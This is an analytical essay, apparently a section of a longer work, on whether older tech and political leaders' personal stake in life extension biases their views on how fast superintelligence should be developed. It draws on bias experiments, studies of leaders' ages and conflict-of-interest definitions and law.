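### When leaders connect death with the pace of AI

At the launch of the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, Ellison talked mostly about medicine. He described how AI could find early signs of cancer in a blood test and design a vaccine against that patient's tumour, which robots could make in about 48 hours. Altman predicted that AI would cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. These claims are about benefits to patients in general. They are also effective publicity for a $500 billion building project, so a speaker of any age would have had reason to make them.

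In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, then 52, argued that if AI were slowed down, people would die whom it could have saved, and that letting them die was a form of murder. But he was writing about other people's deaths, and his argument would be just as strong or weak if he were 25. Its main weakness is that it leaves out the people a rushed launch might kill.

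In a podcast interview in July 2025, Dario Amodei said that his father had died of an illness that became far more curable only a few years later. He was angry at critics who accused him of wanting to hold AI back, and he wanted them to know that he understood the harm delay can do. Yet a little over a year later, Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Fortune reports that leaders of companies developing the most advanced models want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and Altman has backed the idea.

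Two men in their early forties support a slowdown even though they expect so much from AI, and that position would suit them personally if they share the worked example's assumptions. The self-interested 45-year-old in that example would wait about eleven years. A slowdown also suits people who are worried about everybody else, so nobody can tell from the men's position alone which consideration carries more weight.

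Donald Trump, who is 80, opposes slowing AI development. According to Fortune, his stated reason is that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Younger opponents of a slowdown often give the same reason.

### Masayoshi Son and the legacy motive

Of the older investors, Masayoshi Son has come closest to connecting his own age with superintelligence. He spoke publicly about both in 2024, when he was 66. That June, he told SoftBank's shareholders that he believed he had been born to bring about artificial superintelligence and that he was completely serious. He expected it within about ten years.

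Son described a purpose for his life and his company. This is a legacy motive, because a person can fulfil a purpose and then die. He may also want to live longer, as most people do, but these remarks are not evidence of it.

Wanting to live longer and wanting a legacy can both make someone hurry, but a person must survive until the treatment arrives to gain extra years, and only until the launch to fulfill a legacy motive. A slightly faster schedule improves a 90-year-old man's chance of survival only slightly. But he could plausibly live another two years, so if his great ambition is to see superintelligence, a launch in two years instead of five matters enormously to him. The very frail, who have the least to gain in years of life, may therefore have the strongest legacy motive.

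A person with a legacy motive also cares who launches the AI. Unlike someone who only wants to stay alive, a person who believes he was born to launch it will not be happy for an equally safe rival to do so first. He has a reason to race even when racing would not help him live longer, and in that respect his motive is more like the ordinary wish for profit.

Wanting to be remembered and wanting to see advanced AI arrive can affect a person's concern for safety differently. Someone who wants future generations to remember him needs them to exist, which gives him a reason to be careful that a purely selfish person near death lacks. Someone who only wants to see advanced AI arrive may not care much about what happens afterward. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive a person has, and many people presumably have both.

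### Old advocates of caution and young advocates of speed

Bernie Sanders, who is 85, is one of the most prominent advocates of slowing AI development. In December 2025 he called for a halt to the construction of new AI data centres, to give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. His age alone would give him as much reason as almost any senator to want speed, but he talks about AI mainly in terms of jobs, inequality and the power of billionaires, and he may not expect it to extend life at all. If he doesn't, he has almost no survival stake in how fast it develops.

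Geoffrey Hinton is stronger evidence against the suspicion. He is 78, he shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, and he thinks superintelligence may well arrive within 20 years. He also expects AI to bring much better drugs and cancer treatment, and he has lost two wives to cancer. He therefore holds most of the beliefs a person would need in order to want speed. Yet he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and in October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. At a conference that summer he said that living forever would be a big mistake, and asked whether people wanted 200-year-old white men to run the world. He apparently wants better medicine but not to live for centuries, and an older person who doesn't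 want to live that long has far less reason to risk launching superintelligence early.

Older leaders could still tend to favour faster AI development because they want to live longer, even if two older men, Hinton and Sanders, resist it for other reasons. But their resistance does show that it would be unfair to infer from someone's age that they want speed.

Some advocates of speed are young. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, was in his early thirties when *Forbes* identified him in 2023 as a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. In the Bryson Gillette poll, the people who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead under present conditions were disproportionately aged 18 to 34. They were also much more likely than other adults to be men and to work in technology.

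The clearest admission of the motive that old leaders are suspected of having comes from a young researcher, Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. During an online argument about speeding up AI in April 2025, he wrote that he selfishly wanted AI to develop fast enough for his parents, his friends and himself to benefit, and that he would accept some extra risk for this, though not an unlimited amount. He added that he was nervous about this view and did not hold it very firmly. Sevilla probably has decades left to live, but his parents have fewer. A young person with ageing parents can therefore have a reason to hurry even if their own risk of dying soon is low.

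## Whether age and personal stakes change what leaders decide

A leader who would benefit personally from faster AI may still set that interest aside when deciding for other people, much as a judge sets aside her dislike of a defendant. Outsiders can't observe how leaders do this inside an AI company. But some researchers have randomly assigned people a side to argue and measured how their judgement changed, and others have compared what older and younger leaders did in office. Very little of this work is about AI, so applying each result to AI takes some interpretation.

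### How a stake distorts honest judgement

Experiments on bargaining suggest that a conflict of interest often distorts people's judgment while they are still working out the right answer. People usually picture a conflict of interest as someone knowing the right answer and giving a different one for personal gain.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein studied this with several versions of a mock lawsuit. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes one in which 98 business students worked in pairs. One student played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of case material and knew that the other had read them too. A judge had read the same material and awarded the motorcyclist $30,560, but the students did not know that. Before negotiating, they guessed the award, and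 close guesses earned them money or points towards their grade.

In the 26 pairs who got no further instructions, the motorcyclist's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the driver's. The reward wasn't the students' only reason to guess accurately, because they had half an hour to settle and each lost $5,000 in pretend legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. Even so, 35% of these pairs failed to settle.

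A 1995 version of the experiment helps show when the distortion happens. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that some pairs learned which side they were on before reading the case, and the others only after reading it and writing down their guesses. Of the pairs who knew their side first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, meaning that people read the evidence differently once they know what they hope to find in it.

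The size of the effect is less certain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's side first again made settlement less likely, but the effect was so much smaller that one of the statistical tests favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success, partly because players who knew their side gave more weight to the legal arguments that helped them, and this accounted for the whole drop in settlements. The bias is probably real, but it probably matters less than the original experiment suggested.

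Students in a classroom game might be easier to sway than professionals. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. The auditors read about five companies whose accounts were hard to judge under the rules. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

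That difference is modest, and when the auditors gave their own valuations, the gap was too small to rule out chance. But the auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form mentioned auditor bias, and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

In their second experiment, Moore and his colleagues put 112 volunteers into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. The advisers privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth, and earned a bonus if they came close to a panel of experts' valuation of $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers were $4.2 million below the experts, but thought their role might have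 lowered their estimate by only about $130,000.

Bias of this kind also develops quickly. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned roles to 391 law students in a classroom simulation of a Supreme Court hearing of a real insider-trading case. Over half of the students who argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with under a fifth of those who argued for the defendant. Most had spent 40 minutes or less on the case.

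Good intentions and warnings do little to help. Spamann reminded some students that he now wanted a neutral observer's opinion, but the reminder made no detectable difference. Babcock and her colleagues had earlier told players about the bias, and the players expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Asking players to list the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated did work. The average gap between the two guesses fell to $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle.

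### From a role to a survival stake

These experiments make it plausible that an older leader could sincerely underestimate launch risk because he hopes to live longer. They don't show that this happens, and some of their results suggest a different conclusion.

Most of the participants were biased by a role, with little or nothing personal at stake. Spamann's students gained nothing if their side was the stronger one. In the company-sale experiment, advisers on a fixed fee were biased too, and paying advisers according to the sale price did not detectably increase the bias. If a role is enough to distort judgement, then running an AI company or investing in one could distort it at any age, and Altman would be as exposed as Ellison. This would make leaders' judgement less reliable in general, but it would not be a reason to worry more about older leaders.

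However, the experiment was too small to settle whether personal gain adds to the bias. It had 56 advisers across six conditions, about nine in each, so only a large effect would have stood out. The sums were also only a few dollars, and it is hard to know whether the results apply when decades of life are at stake.

A motorcyclist who exaggerates his case in a lawsuit may get more money, but a 75-year-old leader who hopes for life extension and exaggerates the safety of a launch may die along with everyone else. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to judge the risk accurately. However, the players in the mock lawsuit also had a selfish reason to be accurate, and they still guessed badly even though it lost them money.

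Estimates of launch risk also leave much room for wishful thinking, because nobody can look up the answer. In the worked example, whether the 75-year-old man wants to wait depends on a modest change in his estimate, and experts' estimates differ by far more than that. A small bias in how he read their arguments could change the date he wanted, and he would believe he was only following the evidence.

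Finally, leaders may have been optimistic about AI before they took the job. Spamann points out that practising lawyers overrate their own side's chances, but that this can't prove the role caused their optimism, because lawyers choose which side to work for. People who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone were presumably less likely to found a company to build it.

### Daughters, bank shares and votes in Congress

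Research on members of Congress suggests that their personal lives sometimes affect their decisions, despite restraints from parties, voters and staff that might cancel out a private bias before it affects a law.

In *Female Socialization* (2008), Washington compared members of Congress who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. Parents don't usually choose a child's sex, so this comparison is close to a natural experiment. Each additional daughter made a member more likely to vote liberally, especially on reproductive rights. Similarly, Adam Glynn and Maya Sen reported in 2015 that American appeals court judges with daughters took feminist positions in cases about gender more often than judges who had only sons.

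The effect on legislators may not have lasted. In *Family Ties?*, published in 2019, Mia Costa and colleagues revisited Washington's question and found little sign of a daughter effect in more recent Congresses. One possible reason is that members now vote with their party so reliably that family has less influence on their votes. If so, a survival stake would also have less influence on any AI bill that divided the parties.

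Daughters are also an imperfect comparison because a father whose daughter changes how he votes is responding to her interests, while older leaders are suspected of serving their own. Concern for family could even counter that self-interest, if grandchildren made an older senator more cautious about AI.

Shareholdings are closer to a selfish stake. In autumn 2008, Congress voted on a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent found that members with more of their own money in financial firms were more likely to support the rescue. But the shares were not assigned at random, so this doesn't show that owning them changed anyone's vote. A member who trusts banks may both buy their shares and vote to save them.

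Researchers can look up what members of Congress own because American law requires members to report it. No such record exists of members' stake in their own survival, so researchers studying it have to start from members' ages.

### What else changes with age

Age is a poor substitute for a direct measure of a leader's personal stake in the future, because a senator of 75 differs from one of 45 in much more than the number of years left. He belongs to a different generation and grew up with different technology. He has probably been in office longer, which gives him more power and less fear of losing his seat. He is also one of the few people who still want such a job at 75 and can persuade voters to give it to them. If he votes differently from the younger senator, any of these differences could be the reason.

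Generation is particularly hard to separate from age. A comparison of 75-year-old and 45-year-old legislators in 2026 also compares people born around 1951 with people born around 1981. Following the same legislators for 20 years would help, but the world would also change during that time.

Researchers have two partial solutions. They can study close elections, where luck largely decides whether an older or a younger candidate takes office. They can also look for sudden changes at a particular age, such as the usual retirement age, since a person's generation and character don't change abruptly on a birthday.

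### Older members of Congress

The best-known American study of legislators' ages is *Lawmaker Age, Issue Salience, and Descriptive Representation in Congress* (Curry and Haydon, 2015). It examined all 13,600 bills that voting members of the House introduced between 2005 and 2008, and identified 463 that mainly concerned older people, on subjects such as prescription drugs, elder abuse and housing. Across all the bills, a sponsor's age made no significant difference to whether a bill fell into this group.

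They then split the bills by how much coverage *The New York Times* gave to the policy area. On subjects with heavy coverage, the sponsor's age again made no significant difference, but members were almost twice as likely to introduce bills for older people when about 21% of their district's residents were over 65 as when about 11% were. On subjects with less coverage, a 62-year-old member was 67% more likely than a 48-year-old to introduce such a bill, and the share of older residents in the district no longer mattered.

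Only 3.4% of all the bills concerned older people, so a 67% increase probably means just one or two more such bills in every hundred. The oldest members also varied a great deal, with some introducing many bills for older people and others hardly any.

The split is open to question because it put Social Security among the subjects with less coverage. Social Security pays pensions to tens of millions of Americans, and politicians are famously afraid to change it. If voters were watching those bills closely, the explanation that members follow their own interests when voters aren't looking is less convincing.

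Curry and Haydon accounted for members' ideology, committee seats and whether their party held the majority, but they did not separate age from generation or years in office. In *An older Congress tends to support more policies that benefit older Americans*, a 2018 summary of the published version, they suggest that older members have a closer personal connection to these subjects. They give the example of Orrin Hatch, a conservative senator in his eighties who championed research on medical marijuana. Younger members may also favor subjects connected to their own lives, since Roll Call reports that they tend to focus on subjects such as child care, and many of them have children at home.

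This evidence is about what members pay attention to, which is different from self-interest. A member may introduce a bill on nursing homes because his friends live in them. The evidence also covers only the introduction of bills, which is easy for a member to do, and most bills never become law.

If the pattern applies to AI, age should matter least on proposals that voters hear about, such as a ban on superintelligence or a halt to new data centres, and more on details that few people read about, such as the wording of an exemption or the budget of a testing agency. A researcher who looked only at famous votes could miss this effect.

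### Mayors in Italy and Japan

*Old and Young Politicians*, by Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano, compares Italian towns that narrowly elected an older mayor with towns that narrowly elected a younger one, since these towns should be much alike. Simply comparing all older and younger mayors would have been misleading, because older mayors in Italy are more often conservative and more often run towns with older populations, according to the World Economic Forum's summary of the research, *Does a politician's age affect their policies?* (2015).

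Over a whole term, older and younger mayors spent and raised similar amounts on average. However, younger mayors were more likely to increase spending before an election, but only when the law allowed them to stand again. Alesina and his colleagues think younger mayors expected longer careers and therefore had more to gain from re-election.

The researchers also considered whether younger mayors were more energetic or more patient. According to another summary of the work, VoxEU's *Does a politician's age matter for policy?*, more energetic mayors should have won more money from higher levels of government in every year of the term, and more patient mayors should have invested more every year. Instead, the extra money and investment came just before elections.

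Here the younger leaders rushed. They had a reason to want quick results, because the long careers ahead of them depended on surviving the next election. A 40-year-old AI executive who has to impress investors before the next funding round is in a similar position.

Older mayors also chose older people for their governing coalitions and executive committees. If AI companies and legislatures work the same way, a leader's age could affect decisions through the people he appoints, even if he never thinks about his own lifespan.

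The political scientist Charles McClean found that younger mayors who won close elections in Japan spent more on child welfare than older ones did. This fits Curry and Haydon's findings better than it fits the Italian ones, since it concerns who benefits from the money rather than when the mayor spends it.

Comparing close elections separates the effect of a mayor's age from the character of the town, but not from other differences between the candidates. The younger winner was also born later and usually has less experience, and voters may have liked the two candidates for different reasons.

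### Heads of government and military disputes

Heads of government's decisions about military force are a closer parallel to an AI launch than a town budget is, because they can put many people's lives at risk. In 2005, Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam published a study of leaders' ages and military disputes between 1875 and 2002. They compared more than 100,000 pairings of countries and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes, which can range from threats of force to wars. The pattern did not hold in personalist regimes, where power is concentrated in one ruler.

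This finding fits the suspicion best. An older leader may feel he has little time left to settle an old quarrel or win a place in history, and so be less willing to wait. His motive would then be legacy, since a war would not extend his life.

But the countries in the study did not choose their leaders at random. Countries may turn to older, more experienced politicians when they feel threatened, and threatened countries have more disputes. Older leaders have also often been in power longer, and may know better which threats they can get away with. The researchers could adjust for some differences between countries, but a country's reasons for choosing an old leader are hard to measure.

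### Chief executives and retirement

Most research on executives suggests that older ones are more cautious. In a 2014 study of American companies, Matthew Serfling found that share prices were less volatile at companies with older chief executives. These executives spent less on research and development and were more likely to buy companies in other lines of business, which spreads risk. Companies took the least risk when both the chief executive and the next most influential executive were older.

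In 2013, Soojin Yim found a similar difference in acquisitions. A company whose chief executive was 20 years older was about 30% less likely to announce one. She attributes this to pay. Chief executives tend to get a large, permanent pay rise after an acquisition, which is worth more to somebody with 25 years of work ahead than to somebody with five. As with the Italian mayors, the younger person has more reason to act early.

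In both cases, selection could explain part of the result. Boards of stable, mature companies may prefer older chief executives, and founders of risky new companies are often young. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta became chief executives of young companies, which would probably have taken large risks under any leader.

In 1991, Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan reported that chief executives of companies with large research programmes spent less on research in their last years in office. Research spending lowers profit in the current year, while the benefits usually go to a successor. The cuts were smaller when the chief executive owned more shares in the company, presumably because the share price reflects what investors expect after the chief executive leaves.

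Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman questioned this kind of result two years later. They found that changes in research spending around a chief executive's departure were mostly due to poor performance. A struggling company may cut its research budget and replace its chief executive at about the same time, even if retirement plays no part in either decision. Outgoing executives seemed to use their discretion only in companies that were already doing badly.

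The most convincing evidence that executives' decisions depend on how soon they will retire comes from takeovers. The target's chief executive usually loses the job, which is a smaller loss for someone about to retire. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen reported in 2015 that successful takeovers were much more common when the target's chief executive was close to 65. A difference between generations is unlikely to explain this, because executives aged 61 and 65 belong to the same generation.

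Jenter and Lewellen also found that shareholders got about as good a price in deals made by executives near retirement as in deals made by younger ones. Younger executives seemed to put their own interests first by resisting deals that would have cost them their jobs. The effect of retirement age was smaller in companies with better corporate governance. So personal time horizons can influence a very large decision, but the person with the short horizon isn't always the one whose judgement is distorted.

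### Why a short horizon can lead to haste or caution

Older heads of government started more disputes, while older chief executives took fewer risks and older mayors were less inclined to spend money before elections. These findings don't fit a general rule that age makes leaders either reckless or careful.

The results make more sense if decisions depend on when the burdens and benefits arrive. Someone with little time left has good reason to hurry if the benefit would otherwise come too late, as may be true of a last chance to settle a border dispute. He has good reason to hold back if he would bear the burden now and someone else would enjoy the benefit later, as with research spending before retirement.

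An older leader's support for AI spending could depend on whether he expects it to produce medical treatments in time to help him. If he doesn't, the spending looks to him like any other research whose benefits go to his successors. He could therefore favour a crash programme or a smaller budget at the same age, depending on how soon he expects treatments to arrive.

Safety work takes time and money now, and most of its benefit goes to people who will be alive long after the launch. An executive who cuts long-term spending before he retires might cut safety research too. He could then make a launch more dangerous without wanting it sooner or thinking about life extension.

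The risks in these studies also differ from the risk of launching a dangerous AI. A chief executive near retirement who makes a bad acquisition can ruin his reputation and savings with little time to rebuild them. If an AI launch killed everyone, he would lose fewer years of life than a younger person would, so the caution that older executives show with company money might not extend to AI launches.

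### How to test age against decisions about AI

None of the studies described here tests whether older leaders make different decisions from younger ones about the pace of AI. A good test would have to compare people of different ages who face the same decision and show that a wish to live longer explains the difference.

Many votes in Congress would not help researchers test whether age affects leaders' decisions, because nearly everyone votes the same way. In July 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Researchers would learn more from looking at which bills members sponsor, which amendments they propose and what committee chairs allow to reach a vote.

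They could then copy the Italian study and compare legislators who narrowly beat a much older or much younger opponent, but it would be hard to find enough of these races. If 50% of the younger winners and 70% of the older winners supported a measure to speed up AI, a researcher would need about 190 close races to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a gap. If elections to the House of Representatives supplied 20 suitable races every two years, that would take nearly two decades. State legislatures have more than 7,000 seats in total and consider many AI bills, so researchers would get an answer much sooner by studying them.

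A difference between older and younger winners would still not show that a survival stake was responsible, because older legislators might trust companies more. Researchers could check this by looking at the same legislators' votes on technologies that nobody expects to extend life, such as cryptocurrency. If older members favoured speed there as well, the explanation would probably be their general view of business. Researchers could also ask legislators, before any vote, whether they expected AI to produce life-extending treatment in their lifetime, since a survival stake should matter only to those who said yes.

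An experiment could test more directly whether personal stakes affect these decisions. Researchers would ask investors, executives and legislators of different ages to choose a launch date for an imaginary superintelligence. They would tell half of the participants, chosen at random, that treatment to reverse ageing would follow soon after the launch, and the other half that it would take at least another century. The rest of the description would be the same.

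Suppose older participants chose to wait six years on average when treatment was a century away, but three years when it was close. Younger participants chose eight years when it was a century away and seven when it was close. The prospect of treatment would then have shortened the older group's wait by three years and the younger group's by one. That two-year difference would be good evidence that a personal stake in survival had affected the choice, and differences in generation or general attitudes to technology could not easily explain it.

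The researchers could also borrow the method used in the mock lawsuit. All the participants would read the same safety evidence and estimate the launch risk, but some would learn about the treatment before reading and others only after giving their estimate. If knowing about the treatment first lowered the older participants' estimates but not the younger ones', the stake would have changed how the older participants read the evidence. If the estimates were the same but the older participants still chose earlier dates, they would be making a different choice with an undistorted view of the risk.

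Participants in such an experiment would know that nobody will die because of their answers, and some would choose the date that made them look responsible. The results would also reveal little about any particular leader. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, too few for a statistical comparison of their leaders' ages to reveal much. Evidence about these leaders would have to come from records of specific decisions, such as minutes and messages that show who asked for an earlier release and what reasons they gave.

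## Whether a wish to live longer counts as a conflict of interest

Nobody has yet shown that older leaders decide differently about AI because they hope to live longer, but rules on conflicts of interest don't require that kind of proof. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if she would have ruled fairly, because she has a reason to favour one side. A wish to live longer might put a leader in the same sort of position, and we can examine whether it does without knowing what motivates his decisions.

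### How to tell whether there is a conflict

Many writers use the definition of a conflict of interest that *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) gave for medicine. The primary interest is whatever a person's job obliges them to put first, such as a patient's health. The secondary interest is something else they care about, such as money, and there is usually nothing wrong with caring about it. The two conflict when the secondary interest tends to have too much influence on the person's judgement about the primary one.

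In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine kept these parts but required only a risk of undue influence. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* sets out the committee's view that a conflict exists whether or not anyone has given in to it, and that someone who points it out is judging the situation rather than the person.

The committee had practical reasons for leaving motives out. Outsiders can rarely discover why someone made a decision, and a serious attempt would intrude on many people's privacy. The people who bear the consequences of a decision often cannot assess it, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage. This weakens the common reply from professionals that others should judge them by their results. The reply is especially weak for AI, because nobody would be left to review a launch that killed everyone.

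The philosopher Michael Davis gives a slightly different definition in *Commentary on Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board*, where someone who is supposed to judge on another's behalf has a conflict if a special connection, commitment or other interest makes them less likely to judge correctly. He counts a conflict as merely apparent if the person can show that they lack the interest. An investor can do this with a record of having sold the shares, but an 80-year-old has no comparable way to show that he doesn't much want to live to 150, which is a good reason to be slow to accuse him.

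The National Academies committee also wanted to limit charges of conflict to circumstances that a policy specifies and past experience supports, so that nobody comes under suspicion merely because a situation looks bad to uninformed people. By this standard, old age is weak grounds for a charge, because nobody has experience of launching superintelligence and the research on older leaders in other fields is mixed.

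If there is a conflict, however, it could be extremely serious. The committee, which developed its criteria for things like consulting fees and free lunches, measured severity by the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship behind it, and how much discretion the person has. It also considered the value of the primary interest, how many people a bad decision could affect, and whether the decision-maker is accountable to anyone. For a leader who firmly expects superintelligence to save him, the secondary interest is his own life, and a bad decision could kill everyone else.

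### What an executive, an investor and a senator owe

Marc Rodwin stresses in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that people have conflicting interests all the time, but that these are a conflict of interest only if they compromise an obligation. An equal stake in living longer can therefore create a conflict of interest for one person but not another.

A chief executive's main legal duty is normally to the company and its shareholders. If a quick launch would both enrich the shareholders and give the chief executive his best chance of a long life, his private wish and his duty both favour launching quickly. He then has no conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, even if the situation is alarming for everyone else. He would have one if he wanted to hurry at the shareholders' expense, for example by spending so much on a crash programme that the company might go bankrupt.

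Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Under Delaware law, directors of such companies must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Public safety is therefore part of the primary interest, and a director's wish to live longer could conflict with it. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so the people at risk have little legal recourse against a director who neglects it.

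Investors who use only their own money usually owe nobody a duty to choose well. A rich man of 80 who funds a reckless laboratory because he hopes to be cured may be doing something terrible by endangering people, but he has not betrayed anyone who relied on his judgement. Masayoshi Son does owe a duty when he invests for SoftBank, because much of that money belongs to other people. Larry Ellison has a similar duty when he acts as chairman of Oracle, but not when he spends his own fortune. These duties mainly protect shareholders from bad investments, and do little for members of the public who fear an AI launch.

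A senator has the widest duty and is the hardest case. Her constituents will also age and die, and many of them may want the treatments as much as she does. If she argues for faster AI on behalf of people in their seventies, she may be representing them, but her younger constituents may need more time for safety work. The National Academies committee called a clash between two legitimate duties a conflict of obligation, and gave the example of a doctor who must keep a contagious patient's secret but also protect others from infection. The senator has a conflict of interest as well only if there is a real risk that her own wish to live longer will sway how she weighs those duties.

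### Whether the interest has to be financial

In 2005 a Scottish judge rejected a claim against Imperial Tobacco over a lifelong smoker's illness. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, while the claimant's experts had worked for nothing. The judge thought the unpaid experts were more biased because they had devoted their careers to the subject.

Bero and Grundy (2016) warn in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that if every belief, ambition and personal experience counts as a conflict of interest, conflicts will seem so common that people can do nothing but disclose them. People then focus less on money, although there is far more evidence that it distorts research.

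Three tests have been proposed for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest. First, it must be possible, at least in theory, to eliminate the conflict. Second, the bias should run in a consistent direction. Third, its influence may spread well beyond one person, as it does when a company sponsors a whole field of research.

Bero and Grundy say that if the only solution is for the person to step aside, the interest is part of who they are and is not a conflict. A wish to live longer fits this description because a decision-maker can't get rid of it the way a researcher can sell her shares. A 75-year-old can't change his age, and if he promised never to take a life-extending treatment, nobody could hold him to it.

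The other two tests give less clear results. The direction of the bias depends on what the person believes, since a 75-year-old who thinks the launch is very dangerous would want to wait. Its reach depends on the person's job. Bero and Grundy accept that personal relationships can create conflicts, and that these conflicts may do more damage when the person has power. The same would presumably be true of a survival stake. It influences only the person who has it, but if that person heads a government or a large AI company, their decisions affect billions of people.

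They also worry about misuse, and cite an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration had kept off advisory panels because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and nobody had been excluded for supporting a drug. A rule about age or health could be misused in the same way in AI. A company that wanted to sideline a critic such as Geoffrey Hinton could claim that he was too old to be impartial.

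Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that an interest can compete with a duty whether or not money is involved. Some interests are hard to remove, which makes a conflict harder to manage but doesn't show that none exists. They point to the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis to observe the disease. The researchers' scientific curiosity led to great harm without any influence from a sponsor.

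Wiersma and colleagues give an example that closely resembles a stake in living longer, in which a committee is deciding whether the state should subsidise a new medicine and one member has an illness that the medicine might treat. They think it reasonable to expect her to declare her illness. The committee could then discuss it or limit her vote without necessarily excluding her. Wiersma and colleagues would require such personal disclosures only where there was evidence of a possible conflict, and would restrict who could see them.

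The committee member has a diagnosed illness, and the medicine exists. An AI leader who is merely old has no diagnosis, and no one could name a future treatment that he would need. The comparison fits much better if he has, say, early Parkinson's disease and has told colleagues that he expects superintelligence to cure it within ten years, but a 50-year-old could be in that position too. The example therefore supports treating some personal stakes in survival as conflicts of interest, but gives little support to treating age as one.

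Most people who write about non-financial interests side with Wiersma and her colleagues. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) examined 206 publications and found that 96% treated such interests as conflicts, while 3% argued against doing so. These figures give Wiersma's position less support than they seem to, because nearly half of the publications were editorials, letters and similar pieces, and people who think the idea is a distraction are less likely to write about it. Only six of the 206 discussed actual instances in research or publishing.

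One of the publications in that review proposed that people should declare an interest if it is pertinent, substantial and immutable, and gave the example of religious belief in research on assisted dying. The proposal treats the fact that someone cannot change an interest as a reason to declare it, whereas Bero and Grundy take the same fact to show that the interest isn't a conflict. A 75-year-old's interest in living longer would be immutable, and it would also be pertinent and substantial if he believed in the treatment.

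Rodwin, one of the sceptics in this dispute, wants to keep the traditional legal definition of a conflict of interest. He argues that if the term covered every source of bias, it would not help identify the cases that need rules. Yet his version of the definition includes conflicts between an obligation and a person's "financial self-interest or other self-interest", and he gives sexual favours and official honours as examples of non-financial rewards.

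Extra decades of life seem to belong with these rewards, because they are a benefit the decision-maker would receive, unlike a religious conviction or loyalty to a scientific theory. Much of the argument over non-financial interests concerns beliefs and commitments, so someone could accept most of what the sceptics say about those and still regard a strong personal stake in living longer as a conflict of interest. The main obstacle is Bero and Grundy's test, which requires that a conflict of interest can be eliminated. The test seems too strict, since a judge obviously has a conflict if she is the defendant's mother, even though she cannot stop being so.

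### What conflict laws leave out

American law is much narrower than these definitions. The main criminal statute, *Acts Affecting a Personal Financial Interest* (18 U.S.C. § 208), applies to executive branch officials and a few others. It makes it a crime for them to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which they know that they, their spouse, their minor child or certain associates have a financial interest. The statute does not apply to the president or members of Congress.

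The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines a particular matter as one that focuses on specific people or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". Broad policy that affects a large and diverse group is not a particular matter. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definition of Particular Matter* gives an industry as an example of such a class.

A survival stake falls outside the statute because it isn't financial, not because of the particular-matter requirement. A rule that made AI developers test their models before release would probably be a particular matter, since it would focus on one small industry, so an official who owned shares in a developer would have to stay out of it. An official of 75 who owned no such shares could help write the rule, however much he hoped that a treatment would arrive in time for him.

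A separate federal rule, *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* in the Code of Federal Regulations, comes closer to covering a wish to live longer. Under it, an employee who is concerned that "other circumstances" cast doubt on his impartiality should use a set procedure to decide whether to take part in a particular matter. An official with a serious illness could use this procedure before working on the testing rule. But he would have to raise the concern himself, and a person whose judgement is biased may not notice the bias.

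Senators have more freedom. Paragraph 4 of the U.S. Senate's *Rule 37 Conflict of Interest* forbids a senator to use the office to advance a bill if a principal purpose is to further "only" the financial interest of the senator, the senator's immediate family or a limited class to which they belong. Because of the word "only", even a senator with a fortune in Nvidia shares could push to relax export controls on AI chips if the bill also had a public purpose. The rule would not cover a wish to live longer, because that interest is not financial and a bill to speed up AI would always have some other purpose.

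Some legislatures' conflict-of-interest rules cover more than money. *Mason's Manual*, a handbook on legislative procedure that a witness quoted to the Oregon Legislature, tells members not to vote on questions in which they have a "direct personal or pecuniary interest". It limits this ban to clear cases, because a member who cannot vote cannot represent anyone. Similar advice to the Vermont Legislature says that senators need not step aside if a vote would affect both them and a larger group.

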